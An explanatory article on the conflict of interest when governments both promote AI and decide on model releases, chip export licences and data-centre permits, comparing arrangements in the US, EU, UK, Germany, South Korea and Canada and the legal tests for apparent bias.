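# Independence of AI and Compute Regulators from Governments That Promote AI

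## What is the conflict when a government both promotes AI and licenses it?

Many governments try to grow their artificial intelligence (AI) industries by funding AI companies, courting foreign investors and setting targets for data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. Many of them also decide, case by case, whether a company may release a model, export advanced chips or build a data centre. These two roles conflict when someone disputes a decision, because the person who settles the dispute is part of a government that has its own reasons for wanting a particular outcome.

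A promoting body is a ministry or agency whose job is to grow, fund or market a country's AI industry. A licensing body decides whether a model may be released or a computing project may go ahead. The two may be separate ministries in one cabinet or separate teams in one ministry, or a single minister may do both jobs.

### The permissions and the people who dispute them

Approval to release a model is the newest of these permissions and the least settled. In June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government an unreleased model for up to 30 days of testing. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models,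 according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. One of them, Fable 5, came back nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August but declined to make it public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

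The other permissions concern hardware and buildings. A compute permit is any official permission a company needs to obtain or run large computing capacity. One example is the chip export licence, which lets a manufacturer sell powerful processors to a buyer abroad. A firm can often work out for itself whether it needs this licence, because governments publish technical thresholds such as processor speed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a similar public threshold for models.

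Planning consent for a data centre is also a permit to build compute, and a local council usually decides whether to grant it. In England, councils must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. A developer can also bypass the council by opting into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, under which a minister decides. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for Members of Parliament, sets out these rules.

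A data centre needs electricity as well as planning consent. In October 2026, Microsoft abandoned its deal for the site of a planned £2 billion AI data centre in Loughton, Essex. The local network operator had reportedly warned that the site might have to wait until the 2030s for enough power, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). A developer who cannot wait that long may want to generate power by burning gas on the site, which is subject to air quality and pollution rules.

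Applicants complain when a licensing body refuses them, but when it approves a project, the complaints come from others, most often neighbours. Nine residents' groups jointly opposed the redevelopment of an old brewery near Brick Lane, in east London, into a site with offices, flats and a data centre. Ministers approved it in July 2026 despite objections from the groups and the council, according to LBC's *Data centre in Brick Lane approved despite fierce opposition*. Competitors may also object, since some permits are scarce. The UK government proposes to reserve future grid capacity for "strategic" data centres, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). A rival outside that category could wait longer for power. Other parts of the state can object too. When a minister has taken over the decision on a scheme that the council supports,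 the only opponents may be residents, interest groups, other government departments or bodies that must be consulted by law, according to the Planning Inspectorate's *Called-in planning applications*.

### Why the government may want a particular outcome

A policy of growth is the mildest interest a government may have. *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), from the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, puts the country's need at 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The UK has about 2 GW of data centres of every kind today and will have only 4.9 GW by 2030, according to the projection in Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. A minister who must answer for that gap has a reason to approve the next project, but not to favour any particular developer. The policy is also public, so objectors know what they are arguing against. The danger is that the minister may decide how much weight to give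 the national need before hearing anything about the site.

A financial stake is a narrower conflict, and evidence cannot remove it. In *Alconbury*, an English case decided in 2001, a developer wanted to turn an airfield into a distribution and warehouse site. Insurance Times reported that the Ministry of Defence owned the land and had agreed to share the profits. After the developer appealed against a refusal, another minister took over the case. Evidence about traffic or noise can change a minister's opinion of a scheme, but the state still earns money only if the scheme is approved. If the government held a stake in an AI company, it might also gain from refusing licences to that company's competitors. The Treasury reports that it already backs British AI companies through a Sovereign AI Unit.

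The government may also be involved as applicant or customer. Under the *Procedural guidance for Section 293D Crown Development applications*, which covers certain building projects by the English state, the applicant sends its documents to the Planning Inspectorate and to a casework team inside the planning ministry. One part of government is then asking another for permission, and neighbours may reasonably wonder whether the second could ever refuse.

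When a government buys AI, its disputes with developers may never reach a court or appeal body. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that federal purchasing power can turn a voluntary review of models into a condition of doing business with the government. A developer with large public contracts at stake may accept a decision it would otherwise fight.

The last interest is an individual official's stated view of the case. The UK growth minister, Dan Tomlinson, called data centres "essential infrastructure" in November 2026, according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. He was talking about data centres in general. If the minister deciding a live application had said the same of that one project, objectors could suspect predetermination, which means deciding with a closed mind rather than holding a prior view that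 can still change. *Guidance on planning propriety* (2021), from England's planning ministry, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), allows ministers to express opinions on general planning issues and to hold tentative views on individual cases, provided they remain open to persuasion.

A minister's stated view is the easiest of the four to deal with, because a colleague can take the decision instead. DLUHC, now MHCLG, excluded ministers and officials from the decision on a planned Holocaust memorial in London if they had spoken publicly about the project or held formal responsibility for it. Changing the minister does not remove a growth target or a profit share, because the replacement serves the same government.

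A government can go further through functional separation, which keeps the officials who promote a project apart from those who decide on it. In MHCLG's *Bedford Entertainment Resort Complex* (2025), a note on a proposed Universal theme park, the ministry listed the people across government who might have helped the promoter and barred them from the planning decision. Such a barrier stops instructions and private lobbying, but it doesn't change the government's policy or any money at stake.

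### Independence and impartiality

Writers on regulation often use "impartiality" and "independence" as if they meant the same thing. The OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence* compares regulators to referees who must be objective, impartial and free from conflicts of interest, "in other words, independent". The difference matters when a permit is disputed. Impartiality means having no bias towards either side, in fact and in appearance. Independence means freedom from direction by others, and it depends on rules about who appoints the decider, how long the post lasts, who sets the budget and who may give instructions.

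Independence and impartiality can exist without each other. A minister may fairly weigh a developer's evidence against the neighbours' and still lack independence, because the minister belongs to the government whose policy is at issue. A commissioner with a fixed term and a protected budget may own shares in the applicant. *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) describes the legal rule as governing the decision-maker's attitude or state of mind. Outsiders cannot inspect that directly, so courts also ask about apparent bias, meaning circumstances in which a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Rules on tenure and budgets are easier to check than anyone's state of mind, which is a large part of why people who want a fair decision ask for independence. The OECD similarly describes independence as a means to better outcomes, not an end in itself.

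Independence from ministers is also different from independence from industry. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Independence*, a reference work for utility regulators, calls for freedom from ministerial interference and from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Moving a licensing body out of a ministry addresses only ministerial interference. Its staff would still depend on AI developers for much of their technical information, and might hope to work for them later. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* adds that consumers and other interest groups also put pressure on regulators. *Independence* also says that a regulator inside a ministry can be an interim solution where expertise is short, which may matter for AI because governments compete with well-paying companies for specialists.

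### Review and appeal

Someone who loses before a licensing body may have two ways to challenge the decision. In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational, but does not decide the matter again. In a merits appeal, a new decision-maker may re-examine the facts and substitute its own decision.

Ireland offers an example of a merits appeal, in which the appeal body judges the project itself. Mayo County Council gave permission in 2025 for a €1.5 billion data centre at Killala, on the west coast. An appeal went to a separate planning body, An Coimisiún Pleanála, which refused permission in September 2026. It found that the developer had not shown that the project would fit the national climate plan, and that evidence of a contract with a renewable energy supplier was lacking, according to The Irish Times' *‘They’re getting electricity for way lower prices’*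 (2026).

A court on judicial review does much less. When the retailer Marks & Spencer challenged a minister's refusal of its plans for a London store, the judge held that the minister had rewritten national policy instead of applying it, as RICS Land Journal reported. The judge did not grant planning permission, and the application went back to the ministry. MHCLG's *Planning applications* lists two decisions for the site, 456-472 Oxford Street, one in July 2023 and another in December 2024. A claimant who objects that the decider has an interest in the outcome may therefore win in court and still have the second decision made by someone with the same interest.

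### One application from start to finish

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield Compute, wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre on farmland outside an English town. That is a twentieth of the 6 GW of capacity the government wants by 2030.

The conflict can begin before Larkfield files an application. Officials from a promoting body may have suggested the site and introduced the company to the landowner. MHCLG lets planning ministers attend meetings at this stage and comment in general terms, but warns them not to express views that could seem to prejudge a later application. A minister who praises the site at an investment summit could already seem to have done so.

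Larkfield then applies to the council. Councillors hear objections about noise and water, give the national need the substantial weight that policy requires, and refuse anyway. The government's growth policy is already a factor in the decision, but it operates openly and through rules that apply to every developer.

Larkfield appeals. A planning inspector would normally decide, but the minister takes the case over. This is call-in in the broad sense, meaning that a minister takes over a decision that another authority would normally make. English officials use that term only for new applications and call taking over an appeal "recovering" it. Ministers can recover an appeal at any stage, even after the public inquiry, according to Designing Buildings' *Recovered planning appeal*. Published policies cover which cases to take, but a minister short of the national target still has a motive to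 take over appeals that an inspector might dismiss.

The inquiry is the best-protected stage because an inspector hears witnesses in public and the parties can test each other's evidence. Government departments may take opposite sides, with the technology ministry supporting Larkfield and a department with environmental duties opposing it. The inspector then writes a report, which might recommend refusal. The minister must take the findings into account but may disagree with the recommendation.

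Improper influence is hardest to see between the report and the decision. The minister for AI might mention Larkfield to a planning minister in a corridor, or the company's chairman might send a text message. MHCLG treats any such approach as a representation, whatever its form. It tells planning ministers to refuse private representations and to report any they receive, so that officials can decide whether the other parties should have a chance to comment. Planning ministers must also declare conflicts of interest before they decide, and MHCLG's examples include a minister's other responsibilities for grants and funding. A planning minister who had approved a grant to Larkfield should let somebody else take the case.

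A minister who approves a data centre may explain in the decision letter that national need outweighs the harm to the area. The minister could have written the same letter after weighing the evidence honestly or after making up their mind months earlier, so objectors closely examine meetings, messages and speeches.

The neighbours now have six weeks to challenge the decision in the High Court. The judge can consider only whether the minister made a legal error, not whether the data centre is a good idea. Such challenges sometimes succeed. In January 2026 the government conceded that its own approval of a data centre at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, contained a "serious logical error" and should not stand (Computer Weekly, *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*). If Larkfield's neighbours win, the court can require a fresh decision, but a minister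 may well make that decision too.

Even if the approval survives, Larkfield still needs power. Under the government's plans of October 2026, a Ministerial Control Centre chaired by the minister for AI will help "strategic" data centres get to the front of the queue for grid connections. *Power For A Promise* notes that the government has not yet decided what "strategic" means. A minister whose job is to promote AI would have a large say in which company gets a scarce permit, and a rival further back in the queue would have no planning inquiry at which to object.

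### The case for leaving the decision with a minister

There is still a serious argument for letting a minister decide. Data centres use around 2.5% of the UK's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that the sector's consumption may rise fourfold by 2030. Deciding how many to allow, and where, amounts to national policy on energy, land and climate. If an independent commissioner makes those choices, voters who dislike them cannot remove anyone from office. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in *Alconbury*, held that in a democracy elected bodies, or people accountable to them, decide what the general interest requires (quoted in *Power to call in is administrative in nature*). According to an older judgment cited in Estates Gazette's report of the case, a minister can properly both make policy and apply it because the minister answers to Parliament for the policy and to the High Court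 for the legality of the decision.

The argument is stronger for some parts of a decision than for others. Elected people should decide how much computing capacity the country should have, but whether Larkfield's cooling fans would keep the neighbours awake is a question of fact, and an election is a poor way to correct a mistake about it. This kind of accountability also requires the public to see what the minister decided and why, which people could not do with the Commerce Department's unpublished letter to Anthropic.

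## Which governments now hold both roles?

As of December 2026, in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, the same executive that promotes AI also makes contested decisions about models or computing power. The UK divides the two roles between ministries, while South Korea gives both to one minister. A Canadian bill that lapsed in 2025 would have done the same as South Korea.

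### The US Commerce Department

The US Commerce Department both regulates and promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote sales abroad of "full-stack" American AI, meaning packages of chips, models and applications. The order aims for the world to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models (*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, George Mason University, 2025). The Secretary of Commerce runs the programme, in which groups of companies propose export packages and the government supports the ones it selects with finance and diplomacy.

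The US Commerce Department promotes selected AI export packages, and its secretary also oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues chip export licences. A package the department promotes may therefore need the department's permission to be exported. BIS shares licence applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can object, so Commerce cannot simply approve an export it favours. But all four departments answer to the president, and the government also collects money from some of the chip sales it permits. An applicant who is refused a licence must appeal first to the Under Secretary who runs BIS.

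### The model-testing centre

Commerce also tests AI models, through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency inside the department. The centre began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported that the group's head welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. The centre got its present name after a September 2026 order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use.

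The centre's mission combines testing with promotion. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works for US dominance of international standards. A March presentation by NIST (2026) put the adoption of AI throughout the US economy first among the centre's focus areas and the secure deployment of US AI fourth. Staff who find a serious flaw in an American model produce evidence against a product that their own centre wants other countries to adopt.

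CAISSI cannot refuse a release, so its influence depends on who receives its findings and whether the public sees them. A change in its reporting lines therefore caused concern in the autumn of 2026. In October The Information reported, according to a Reuters summary on CNA, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relying on two former officials, described an informal arrangement under which CAISSI officials report to a White House office. The centre still formally belongs to Commerce, so outsiders cannot easily tell who could order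 its staff to change or withhold a finding.

Critics of the move fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials may alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce was a reason for the move. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The funding argument has some merit, because the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A testing body that cannot afford enough specialists will miss problems however independent it is. But more funding would not make the centre freer to publish results that embarrass the White House.

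The centre was not independent before the move either. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days, after the White House realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Past employment at a company is a fair reason to doubt someone's impartiality towards it, but the usual remedy is to keep the person out of that company's cases. Removing him altogether showed that the director had no security of tenure.

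Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director. Fall reportedly held talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to the models that Commerce had restricted in June, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He was thus negotiating for the department that imposed the restriction while he was head of the testing centre.

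The centre still publishes some of its work, despite reports that it has stopped. De Mooy wrote that the administration had reportedly told it, days after the June order on model testing, to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press. But the centre's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives people with a task. If results for American models stay private, buyers will see only the weaknesses of foreign competitors.

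### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Commerce has only a small formal role in reviewing new models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They only have to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST. The director of the NSA determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of how well it can carry out cyber operations.

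This separates promoters from deciders only weakly. The NSA has no mandate to grow the AI industry, but its director must consult the president's science and technology adviser, who also advises on the export programme, and the order's stated policy is to promote AI innovation and security together. The government's 30 days of access also come before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", and officials help choose those partners, so the government influences which companies get early access to a valuable product. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government.

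The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. It also warned of gaps in coverage if developers declined to take part.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework that officials finished in August covers closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition has a clear definition. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Various officials conduct the review rather than a single office, so a developer with a complaint may not know whose impartiality to question. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies receive the details.

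In September a non-profit sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The defendants are Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

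The government's index of the records it withheld partly shows how the process works. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The non-profit had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework, and the government pointed to a draft executive order, which it withheld too. Its grounds for withholding included national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Those grounds may justify hiding test methods and customer lists, but they are harder to apply to the rules on who decides and how a developer can object.

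The first major release after the June order showed how much a voluntary system can achieve. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses this sequence to argue that the government now approves releases in practice. It warns of a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model but allows the release of a model from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. The article also accepts that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's model, and that the executive may need power to restrict a dangerous one. De Mooy likewise considers review before release reasonable in principle,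 but wants written reasons and a right of appeal to another government authority.

In October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to keep the United States in the lead in AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The chairman therefore helps run a programme for American leadership in AI while also leading a commission that investigates companies.

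### The European Commission

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It exercises this power through its AI Office, which can demand documents and test models. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

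The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate for digital policy, not a separate agency. The Commission set it up in 2024 with units for innovation and research excellence as well as for compliance and safety. The EU treaties require the Commission and its members to act independently of national governments, so a member state cannot order leniency towards a company it favours, but they do not separate the Commission's regulators from its own industrial policy.

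That policy now includes "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI models. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It hopes to raise more than €30 billion, including up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened.

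EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states that buys supercomputers, will choose the winners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the Commission had expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals for 60 locations. She added that the Commission had helped interested companies a lot in forming consortia, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission sits on EuroHPC's governing board, so it will have a say in choosing among bidders it has helped.

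The Commission could have to regulate AI models made by companies in these consortia. Spain's bid brings together the national and Catalan governments, a bank, a construction group, the telecoms company Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, which makes compressed AI models. EuroHPC and 18 member states will also buy computing time from the winning sites. If the AI Office later considered withdrawing a consortium member's model, the Commission would be acting against a company whose computing centre it had helped to fund. No such case can arise yet, because bids in the category Spain has entered are due on 30 December 2026 and the Commission expects to announce awards early in 2027.

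A provider that the Commission fines can challenge the fine in the EU's General Court. The AI Act gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, the courts can only annul what is unlawful. The Commission must also apply published legislation and give reasons, so a provider knows more about the case against it than a US developer does under an unpublished framework.

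### Article 70 and Germany's independent chamber

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, which cover products and uses of AI such as recruitment software. Article 70 requires these authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have adequate money and staff. It does not set a fixed term of office, limit the grounds for dismissal or explicitly prohibit ministerial instructions. EU data protection law is much stricter, requiring "complete independence" and forbidding supervisors to take instructions from anybody. A government could reasonably argue that a unit inside a ministry satisfies Article 70 if officials do not interfere in individual cases. Article 70 does not apply to the AI Office.

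Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections, where it could affect people's liberty or political rights. For these uses, a member state must assign oversight to either its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

Germany chose the second option in a bill that the federal cabinet adopted in February 2026. The bill makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecoms, post and railways, the main AI authority. An independent chamber inside the regulator supervises the sensitive uses, while the regulator's ordinary staff oversee most commercial AI products. The chamber has no role in planning consent for data centres, and the AI Office keeps control of general-purpose models. The bill also gives the regulator the job of supporting innovation, for example by advising smaller companies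 and running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision.

The German plan is useful mainly as a design model. It gives one group of decision-makers special protection without creating a new agency, which keeps the technical staff in one place. The protection is narrow, however, because Germany applies it only where EU law requires it.

### The British ministries

In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) both promotes AI and contains the AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI. The institute tests models by agreement with developers but cannot stop a release, and no UK body licenses models. The two roles are in separate ministries for data centres. DSIT promotes AI, while the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government handles contested planning applications for data centres in England.

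The separation between the two ministries depends more on political practice than on law. Planning legislation gives powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any of the senior ministers who hold that title. The prime minister can move responsibilities between them without a new Act of Parliament, and could legally dismiss a planning minister who repeatedly refused data centres that DSIT wanted.

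The two roles are less separate for other permits, such as grid connections, where the AI minister will have a say in who gets connected first. The Department for Business and Trade promotes British exports and also includes the unit that licenses exports of sensitive technology. The US Commerce Department is set up in much the same way.

Appeal rights in planning also depend on who loses. A developer refused by a council can appeal on the merits, but neighbours whose objections the council rejects can only seek judicial review.

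### South Korea and Canada

South Korea combines both roles in a single ministry more fully than the other governments do. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the country's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. The minister draws up a plan for the industry every three years and supports research, training data and data centres. The minister can also investigate companies, order them to stop or correct a breach, and impose fines. A company unsure whether its product counts as "high-impact" AI, which carries extra duties, can ask the minister to decide.

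The risk of bias is limited for now because the penalties are small. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to collect any for at least a year. The Act does not require a licence to release a model. Companies may care more about which of them the ministry supports. In 2025 it selected five teams, including ones led by Naver Cloud and LG AI Research, to build national AI models with state help. If the ministry later investigates a competitor, that company could argue that the minister has a stake in its rivals' success. It could challenge a corrective order directly in court or before the Central Administrative Appeals Commission, a body outside the ministry that can overturn decisions for being unlawful or unjust.

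Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. Under the bill, the minister of industry would have made orders about high-impact AI systems, including orders to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could have named a senior official of the industry department as AI and Data Commissioner to help the minister and exercise any powers the minister delegated.

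Critics, including the law professor Teresa Scassa, objected that the commissioner would be a subordinate of the minister charged with growing the industry. The weakness was clear from a comparison with the bill's privacy part, which created a tribunal to hear appeals from the privacy commissioner's decisions. A company facing an order about its AI system could have sought only judicial review. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments to strengthen the commissioner's role, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

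The table compares arrangements by decision, because one government may treat chips, models and buildings differently. The German and Canadian rows describe bills.

| Decision | Promoter | Decider | Who can dismiss the decider | First appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export licences | Commerce Department | BIS, inside Commerce | President | Under Secretary who runs BIS |
| US review of new models | White House and Commerce | NSA director decides which models count; several officials carry out the review | President | None published |
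| EU rules on general-purpose models | European Commission | European Commission, through the AI Office | European Parliament can remove the whole Commission; the Commission's president can make one member resign | General Court, which can also change the amount of a fine |
| Germany, sensitive uses of AI (bill of 2026) | Federal government, with some support tasks for the regulator | Independent chamber in the Bundesnetzagentur | Under the EU conditions, dismissal only for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post | Administrative courts |
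| English data centres called in by a minister | DSIT | Planning minister, MHCLG | Prime minister | High Court, on legal errors only |
| South Korean orders under the AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | The same ministry | President | Central Administrative Appeals Commission or a court |
| Canadian orders on high-impact AI (lapsed bill) | Minister of industry | The same minister, with a commissioner's help | Prime minister for the minister; the minister for the commissioner | Federal Court, by judicial review |

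## What do fair-hearing and impartiality rules require?

A president or prime minister can dismiss at will most of the officials who decide on AI permits. The law seldom bars such officials from deciding disputes, but it does control how they decide them. In common-law countries, these controls developed from two old rules: nobody may judge their own case, and whoever decides must hear each side. Judges first applied these rules to courts and later extended them to officials. The High Court of Australia, in *Ebner v The Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), traced the requirement of an impartial tribunal back to Magna Carta. It added that courts must sometimes adapt the principle for officials, few of whom have a judge's security of tenure.

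Together the two rules produce a checklist for a licence decision:

- The licensing body warns the company what it proposes to do and under what power.
- The licensing body discloses the evidence against the company, or a usable summary if some of it is secret.
- The company has enough time to answer. For a claim about what a model can do, that may mean time to run tests.
- The person who decides has an open mind and no disqualifying interest in the outcome.
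- The decision comes with reasons that deal with the company's main points.

The duty to hear each side requires notice, disclosure and time to answer, and the rule against judging one's own cause requires decision-makers to keep an open mind. The requirement to give reasons came later, and English common law still has no general duty to give them, although statutes often impose one and judges have found one in many kinds of case.

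How much procedural protection a company can insist on depends on what it stands to lose. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), an English case about a man who wanted a boxing manager's licence, the judge distinguished between taking a licence away and refusing to grant one. Someone about to lose a licence should be told the charges and have a chance to answer them. A first-time applicant could expect an honest and unbiased decision, but not necessarily a hearing or reasons. On that approach, a developer has a stronger claim to these protections when the government wants to withdraw a deployed model than when it holds back a new one.

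### How courts test for apparent bias

Actual bias is very hard to prove, so most challenges rely on apparent bias. The leading British test comes from the House of Lords decision in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually called *Porter v Magill*. An auditor investigating a council's discounted home sales, which had cost the council about £31 million, announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference. A security guard was apparently watching over a stack of binders marked with the auditor's firm's name.

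Lord Hope asked whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would "conclude that there was a real possibility that the tribunal was biased", and he decided that the observer would not. The auditor had promoted himself, but he had also stressed that his findings were provisional, and he later dropped the finding of wilful misconduct against three people. Lord Hope gave no weight to the auditor's own assurances that he was unbiased. A minister's statement in a decision letter that they kept an open mind about a data centre is therefore weak evidence, and records of meetings would be much better.

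Canada's test comes from a dispute that looks more like an AI licensing case. Several companies were competing for permission to build a gas pipeline from the Arctic. Marshall Crowe, the chair of the National Energy Board, had been president of a state-owned corporation that took part in studies of such a pipeline, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Prior Relationships and the Law of Bias*. That work had involved him with one of the applicants. In *Committee for Justice and Liberty v National Energy Board* (1976), the Supreme Court of Canada disqualified him, even though he had been representing the government in that work, as *Attitudinal Bias* (1977) explains.

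Canadian courts now use the wording of a judge who dissented in that case. He asked whether an informed person, "viewing the matter realistically and practically" and having thought it through, would think it "more likely than not" that the decision-maker would fail to decide fairly, consciously or not. Riverview Legal Services' *Apprehension of Bias* quotes the passage from a later Ontario judgment.

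Crowe's case shows that an official who has helped one applicant may not then choose between that applicant and its rivals, even if the official gave that help in public service. An official who had helped assemble one consortium's bid for an AI computing centre would face the same objection. But the objection was to Crowe personally, and the court did not hold that the whole Board, or the government that appointed it, was unfit to license pipelines.

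The Australian test has the lowest threshold on paper. Under *Ebner*, a judge must step aside if a fair-minded member of the public could reasonably fear that the judge "might not bring an impartial mind" to the case. The High Court of Australia required anyone making this allegation to identify what could lead the judge to decide other than on the merits and explain how it could have that effect. The judge in *Ebner* was a possible beneficiary of a family trust that owned 8,000 to 9,000 shares in a bank that was helping to fund the case. He could still sit because the outcome could not have affected the share price.

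An objector who shows only that a ministry promotes AI has completed only the first of those steps. The objector must also connect that interest to the particular decision, for example by pointing to a minister's public promise that the site would open by a certain date. The interest need not be financial. The Australian barrister John Griffiths notes that the same test covers judges and officials, but that how it applies depends on the official's role and powers. Courts expect ministers to have policies, so a minister's general enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to be disqualifying.

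The differences in wording may matter less than they seem to. Before *Porter*, English and Scottish courts used different tests, but the English Court of Appeal concluded that both would lead to the same result in the overwhelming majority of cases.

### Why one US agency may investigate and decide

US courts begin by presuming that officials are honest. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, for practising under another name, letting an unlicensed physician perform abortions at his clinic, and splitting fees. The board then planned a hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

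The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that combining investigation and judging does not by itself violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Larkin had to overcome the presumption that the board members were honest and show that, given ordinary human weakness, the risk of prejudgment was too high. The court compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides over the trial. Finding enough evidence to bring a charge is a different task from deciding whether the charge is true, and an official can do the first without making up their mind about the second. The court also worried that a strict rule would disrupt many agencies that worked well.

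*Withrow* has limits. The court listed situations in which the probability of bias is too high to tolerate, including when the decision-maker has a financial interest in the outcome or has been personally abused or criticised by the party before them. The second situation could matter to an AI developer that has publicly quarrelled with the official who controls its licence. The court also left room for challenges based on the special facts of a case, and distinguished earlier rulings that require someone other than the original decision-maker to hear an appeal.

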